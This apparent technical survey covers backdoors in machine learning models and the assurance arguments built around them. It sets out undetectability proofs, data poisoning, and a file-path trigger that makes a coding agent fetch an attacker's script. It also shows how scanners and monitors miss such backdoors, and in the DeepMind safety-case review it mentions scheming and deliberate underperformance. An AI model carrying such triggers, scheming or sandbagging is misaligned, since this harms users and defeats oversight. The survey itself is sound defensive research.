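*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, for some networks, no practical search can find the backdoor. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which lets them slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

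What the theorem covers depends on the defender's access:

- **Inputs and answers only.** An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The defender cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.
- **Weights and training data as well.** The theorem covers two simple kinds of network. For one, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a random network.

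A defender who could efficiently detect one of these backdoors from the weights could also solve the corresponding lattice or clique problem. A better version of spectral signatures, for example, would not help unless it also solved that problem.

The networks are simple, which is a serious limitation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that both have only one hidden layer. In the lattice version, someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Other researchers have extended the theorem to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the methods far from practical.

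One undetectability result covers deep networks. The attacker holds a key for finding pairs of distant inputs that produce almost the same output. Even a defender with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored weights from clean ones, provided that the first layer compresses the input enough. The proof also requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so the proof does not cover them. The undetectability results rule out an efficient detector that works on every network, but they do not show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable.

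An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom than one who runs the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs such a rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training also fails to install it.

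Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and did no better than chance when it was hard. This is good news for defenders, but they need examples of triggered inputs, which they often get only after an incident. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

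### Whether the advances of 2026 affect the assumptions

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm is still far from polynomial and does not speed up every problem in NP, the broad class that includes 3-SAT. The undetectability theorem requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so the refutation does not invalidate it.

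In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive attacks on lattice problems from the same advance. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time under certain conditions, but would beat existing methods only on astronomically large problems.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices, announced in November, is a larger theoretical advance. These lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. For some of them, the algorithm runs in about n^(log n) time, slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only at sizes much larger than those in use. The undetectability theorem relies on lattices without this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s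 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on those lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker could use an unaffected one. None of the results directly concerns planted cliques. The theorem's assumptions therefore still stand, and even if one failed, defenders would not automatically have a practical detector.

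### A game between an attacker and a defender

The defender has an easier task at run time, when a particular input is available to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from this source.
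3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and must decide which it is.

The defender can see how the function works. Both functions must belong to the same known class, such as all networks of a certain design.

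Defence is possible only if the trigger is random. Otherwise, the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

The outcome depends on how flexible the class is, because a more flexible class has more room for hidden exceptions. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

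Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender labels many small random samples of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from each sample, and takes a vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the vote usually gives the original answer. This resembles the vote in partition aggregation, except that the labels come from the suspect model.

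In their proof, the defender loses with a probability of at most about

15 × VC dimension × ε

If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this is 1.5%. Even with a VC dimension of a trillion, a backdoor would be rare enough if it affected only 3 in 10²⁴ inputs. But the general learning method takes exponential time, so no one could run it on a large network.

An efficient defender can use the same strategy if an efficient learning algorithm exists for the class. For the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that scrambling can make any two programs with the same behaviour look the same. The trigger in this proof is a single one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, and a defender with unlimited computing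 power would almost certainly recognise it.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a billion reaches any particular answer that is 30 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 answers, at most about one in a million goes that deep. A rare backdoor takes a long series of questions to reach, so the defender can reject inputs that go unusually deep.

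Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other kinds of function, but nobody has yet found one for large neural networks. They also describe a logical formula with a backdoor whose trigger gives no single part of the formula an unusual combination of values, so a monitor that checked each part separately would miss it.

The random trigger is another limitation. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in models that learn by themselves to behave well only while they seem to be in training, and in that case nobody selects the trigger at random. A defence based on learning could also fail, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour.

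### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs. The defender works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's outputs on other inputs, without running the model on the suspicious input itself.

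Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear rule and an attacker has chosen the input x*. The defender picks two other points on a line through x* so that each on its own looks like a random input. If the points are 1 and 2 units from x* in the same direction and the model outputs 5 and 7, extrapolating gives 3 at x*. The defender never queries the model at x*, so even a backdoored output of 100 there would not affect this estimate. The model could still be wrong at a few random points, so the defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

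This works because a model that is accurate on average must be right on most random inputs. Randomized smoothing, a common alternative, queries the model at many points close to x*, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of x*.

The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers describe an input, and the defender needs no labelled examples. However, the method magnifies the model's errors. In the basic version, if 100 numbers describe each input and the defender wants an answer within 1 of the correct rule's answer, the model must already be accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

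Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for producing a whole clean model. It works when a few simple patterns largely determine the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the patterns, then estimates their strength from trusted data. The resulting model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

All these guarantees require two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of trusted examples. Second, the correct answers must follow a suitable rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, on a known distribution of inputs that the attacker does not control. The defender usually has to assume the second condition.

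Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing code meets the second condition. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. For the language models now in use, defenders still depend on removal methods whose effects they can measure but which they cannot prove complete.

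## Building an assurance argument from the evidence

An engineer who cannot prove that a model has no backdoor may still have to decide whether to use it. In safety-critical industries, engineers justify such decisions with an assurance argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, they usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

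Suppose a company wants a coding agent to edit its software, run tests and type commands. The company has downloaded an open-weight model that an outside group made by fine-tuning a well-known developer's base model for coding. The group has published its fine-tuning data, and the company can get the base model from the developer, but the pretraining data is secret. An attacker could have poisoned either the fine-tuning data or the checkpoint, the two routes that Minnich and colleagues describe.

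### Claims, evidence, scope and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this model has no backdoor". Evidence is anything that establishes relevant facts, such as a scan report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "argument" for the reasoning that connects the two.

This reasoning is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for supporting the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence. The company would make the same mistake if it supported the claim that its model has no backdoor with a clean scan report, without explaining why the scan would have found one if it existed.

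The argument's scope is the set of conditions under which it holds. For the company, these are the exact model files, the agent's tools and the kind of work it does. Lee and colleagues warn that outside providers can update an online model without notice, so its users may no longer be running the version they assessed. A downloaded model avoids this problem, and the company can check that the files haven't changed by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and comparing it each time the agent starts. The company would still have to revisit the argument after fine-tuning the model or giving the agent a new tool.

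A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, the scan may have looked only for short strings when the real trigger is a topic. In response to a defeater, the company can collect more evidence, narrow the claim, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

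Buhl and colleagues also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence. This is a real danger if a company writes the argument after deciding to use the model, so the company should ask people outside the project to look for defeaters.

### What AMLAS asks for

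The best-developed method for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers fill in a template that links claims to evidence. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

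Several of these records would help in a search for backdoors. Developers log how they collected, labelled and altered the data, and why they chose their training methods. Testers log what they tested and how they kept the test data hidden from the developers. Engineers list the errors they expect from the model so they can design the rest of the system to cope with those errors.

AMLAS requires engineers to check that the data covers the conditions the system will meet. In one example, a classifier has to recognise 43 traffic signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Engineers can list the combinations that have no images and explain why each gap is acceptable. But none of the combinations includes a backdoor trigger, such as a small sticker.

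The rule that test data must be separate from training data has a similar weakness. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires this separation for all kinds of testing. The separation prevents a model from passing by memorising the answers, but it also tends to keep an attacker's trigger out of the tests, as happened with the stamped digits.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for developers who train a model themselves on labelled examples, but the company in the example controls only the last stages. Feakins and colleagues argue that evidence should cover a system's whole life. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their development, not just because they passed their tests. The company therefore has to ask its suppliers for records of the earlier stages, and if those records don't exist, their absence is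 a defeater.

### Five narrower claims

The company cannot support the claim that its model has no unspecified behaviour, because nobody has a complete list of the model's behaviours to check. It can make five narrower claims instead.

| Claim | Evidence that counts | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has covered the data sources | Records of origin and a search for poison in each dataset | An unlisted source, or poison that the search missed |
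| It has searched for certain classes of trigger | Scan results, and detection rates on backdoors planted in copies of the same model | A trigger or target behaviour outside those classes |
| Its tests have exercised the model's internal parts | Coverage on realistic tasks, with an explanation of the gaps | A backdoor in neurons that ordinary tasks also use |
| It can account for the changes from the original | A comparison with weights obtained directly from the base model's developer | A backdoor in the base model, or one hidden among legitimate changes |
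| It monitors the agent in operation | Tests in which the monitor stops a known backdoor in time | A trigger that looks normal, or an alarm that comes after the command has run |

**Data sources.** The company can search the published fine-tuning examples. It could also fine-tune the base model on those examples itself and use that model instead of the downloaded one. This would avoid any backdoor that the group, or someone with access to its files, had added to the weights, leaving only the risk of poisoned data. The company cannot check the pretraining data, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for a simple backdoor. The claim should therefore cover only the fine-tuning data, and the company should list poisoned pretraining data as an open defeater.

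Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that a useful scanner should make no assumptions about the trigger or the target behaviour. But Microsoft's scanner checks only for identical replies and vulnerable code, so it might miss the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents. Microsoft could also test whether a candidate string changes the commands the agent types.

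The company can also measure how well a scan works on its own model by fine-tuning known backdoors into copies, including some triggered by file paths, and counting how many the scan finds. If the scan found all 30 of 30 planted backdoors, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind would be below about 10% at 95% confidence. Someone other than the person running the scan should plant the backdoors, so that nobody tunes the scan to find those particular ones.

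The claim about internal parts is the weakest. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage as possible evidence but say that it is "not strictly analogous" to coverage of code. The poisoned digit classifier reached 100% on the basic measure of neuron coverage while its backdoor still worked. The company can learn from low coverage that its tests leave out some kind of work, but it should treat high coverage as almost no evidence against a backdoor.

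The company can check the supplier's account of how it changed the base model. Suppose the supplier says it used LoRA, which limits the update to each weight matrix to a small number of independent components (its rank), often between 8 and 64. The company can subtract the base model's weights from the supplied model's and apply singular value decomposition to each difference. Apart from rounding errors, each difference should have no more than that number of components, and matrices the supplier says it left alone should be unchanged. A mismatch would show that the supplier's description is wrong, but not that the model has a backdoor. The weights could also match the description if the supplier had used LoRA to train in a backdoor.

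Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to monitor a model's outputs and internal states during operation, and to show that the system responds acceptably when the monitor finds an error. The company could test this by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, with a trigger that makes the agent try to create a certain file. The test succeeds only if the monitor stops the command before it creates the file and someone follows up on the alarm.

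Even good evidence for each claim leaves considerable doubt about whether all of them are true. If the argument depends on five independent claims and the company is 90% confident in each, its overall confidence is only 59%. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which part of an argument about cyberattacks had seven components and each needed 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall.

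These figures assume that one false claim ruins the whole argument, but an argument with several separate lines of support can still hold if one of them fails. The company could therefore make the more modest claim that it searched for certain kinds of backdoor and found none, and that any backdoor it missed could do only limited harm.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that 1% of models like the company's have a backdoor. The company runs the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues, which detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

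Among 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor. The scanner would flag 88 of them and miss 12.

| False alarm rate | Clean models passed | Clean models flagged | Chance of a backdoor after a pass | Chance of a backdoor after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 0 | 0.12% | 100% |
| 1% | 9,801 | 99 | 0.12% | 47% |
| 21% | 7,821 | 2,079 | 0.16% | 4% |

The general formula for a pass is

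p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability before the scan, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

A clean scan therefore lowers the probability from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.16%. The false alarm rate hardly affects this result, but it matters a great deal if the scanner flags the model. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. In practice, a flag also comes with a candidate trigger, which the company can try in an isolated system on both the downloaded model and the base model. The results should soon move the probability well above or below 4%.

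The detection rate is uncertain too. With 36 successes in 41 attempts, it could be as low as about 76% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would be 0.24% to 0.31%.

More importantly, the 87.8% applies only to backdoors like those in the tests, which gave a fixed reply, while the company is more worried about a command that runs an attacker's script. Suppose that only some of the backdoors an attacker might use resemble those in the tests, and that the scanner misses all the others. If there are no false alarms, the results are:

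| Backdoors that resemble those tested | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| One in ten | 0.91% |

In the last case, the company has learned almost nothing from the scan. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth, so the company should report the result as "no fixed-reply backdoor found" and not as a probability that the model is clean.

### Why scans cannot simply be multiplied

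The company might run a second scanner that also misses 12% of backdoors. If the two scanners made mistakes independently, only about 1.5% of backdoors would be missed by both, and two clean results would lower the probability of a backdoor to 0.015%.

But scanners often miss the same models. Suppose that 10 of the 100 backdoored models have triggers that neither scanner can find, such as a topic or a writing style, and that each scanner also misses about two of the other 90. Even if those other misses are independent, both scanners miss about 10 models, and the probability of a backdoor after two clean results is 0.10%. This is about seven times the figure obtained by multiplying the miss rates, and only slightly lower than the probability after one clean scan.

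Published results suggest that this kind of overlap is likely. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, their scanner and BAIT both did worst on the backdoored versions of the DeepSeek model and best on those of Phi-4-mini. Both scanners are also designed mainly for fixed replies. The company can measure the overlap by running both on the same planted backdoors and counting those they both miss. A comparison of the weights would probably add more than a second scanner of the same type, because it does not depend on the model reproducing its training data or repeating a fixed reply.

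The same problem has come up in a safety case for a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Much of the evidence came from tests of the model's abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the tests of stealth were less independent than one would assume from their number, and that the tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) covered too narrow a range.

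The reviewers also objected that the tests did not rule out deliberate underperformance, and that it was unclear whether the deployed system would have tools or accumulated context that the tested one lacked. They concluded that the results moderately supported claims about the test tasks but only weakly supported claims about real use. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision.

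A backdoor search leaves the same gap between what the tests observed and what the model might do in untested situations. The company can at least avoid the problem that tools create by scanning and testing the agent in the exact configuration it will deploy.

### Limiting the harm from a missed backdoor

Hawkins and colleagues require less of the model if other parts of the system can prevent a wrong output from causing harm. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends four such measures for agents: granting them only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated sandbox, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

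The company could have the agent work on a copy of the code in a sandbox that has no customer data and no passwords for live systems. The sandbox could allow connections only to the company's store of approved software packages. Suppose the model has the backdoor from Hu and colleagues. A file path triggers it, and the agent tries to download a script from the attacker's address. The network filter blocks the connection and logs the attempt. The block prevents the harm, and the log gives the company good evidence of a backdoor that its scans missed.

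These measures work much less well if the target behaviour is to write vulnerable code. The agent is supposed to write code, so it can do this without any forbidden connection or permission. The harm comes later, when the company runs the code outside the sandbox. To prevent it, the company needs to have the code checked separately, by a person or by a tool that does not rely on the same model.

Human approval works only if people have time to consider each request. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If the agent asked for approval 200 times a day, most people would soon stop reading the requests. The company should therefore require approval only before the agent changes permissions, runs a command outside the sandbox or adds code to the product. The person should see the exact command or change, because the agent's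 summary could leave out the harmful part.

These limits provide more independent support than a second scanner would. A network filter blocks an unknown address whether the trigger was a string, a topic or a date. The limits and the scanner are not fully independent, however, because subtly vulnerable code can pass both the scanner and the sandbox.

### Standards and law

Aviation does not yet have a published equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on one together since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The document is still a draft in early December 2026, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives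 a target of 31 December.

The same group is drafting separate reports on information security, also due on 31 December, and on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. An engineer who wants guidance on data poisoning or reinforcement learning agents may therefore need these reports as well as the main standard.

EASA published a third proposed version of its AI guidance in June 2026. The agency expects evidence that a system performs its intended function within stated operating conditions, and notes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Its suggested questions for applicants include how they selected and protected their data, and how they will detect cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions fit well with the claims about data and monitoring, but they do not specify how thorough a search for backdoors must be.

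If the company's agent wrote aircraft software, EASA's principle on tool qualification would also apply. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This gives the company a strong reason to put its effort into checking the agent's code.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or pre-trained components, such as a downloaded base model. The article doesn't specify a detection rate or a test. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the company might not have to comply.

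The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through EASA's own rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward this.

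NIST AI 100-2, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in March 2025, classifies attacks on machine learning, including backdoor poisoning, and describes possible defences. It is voluntary and sets no threshold for an acceptable model. The company can use its list of attacks to look for defeaters, but following the classification is not evidence that a model is clean.

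### What developers have reported

Microsoft published the most directly relevant work, its scanner in February 2026 and its research on edited neurons in November 2026. Pogorelec quotes a Microsoft researcher as saying that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. The detection rates come from models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, so they help a user judge the methods but are not evidence that any particular commercial model is clean.

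Other developers have reported on wider risks from their models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. But a model with a low risk of sabotage in ordinary use could still contain a planted trigger. For the company's purposes, the base model's developer would need to state which data sources it checked, which kinds of trigger it searched for, how many planted backdoors its methods found, and the hash of the files it tested.
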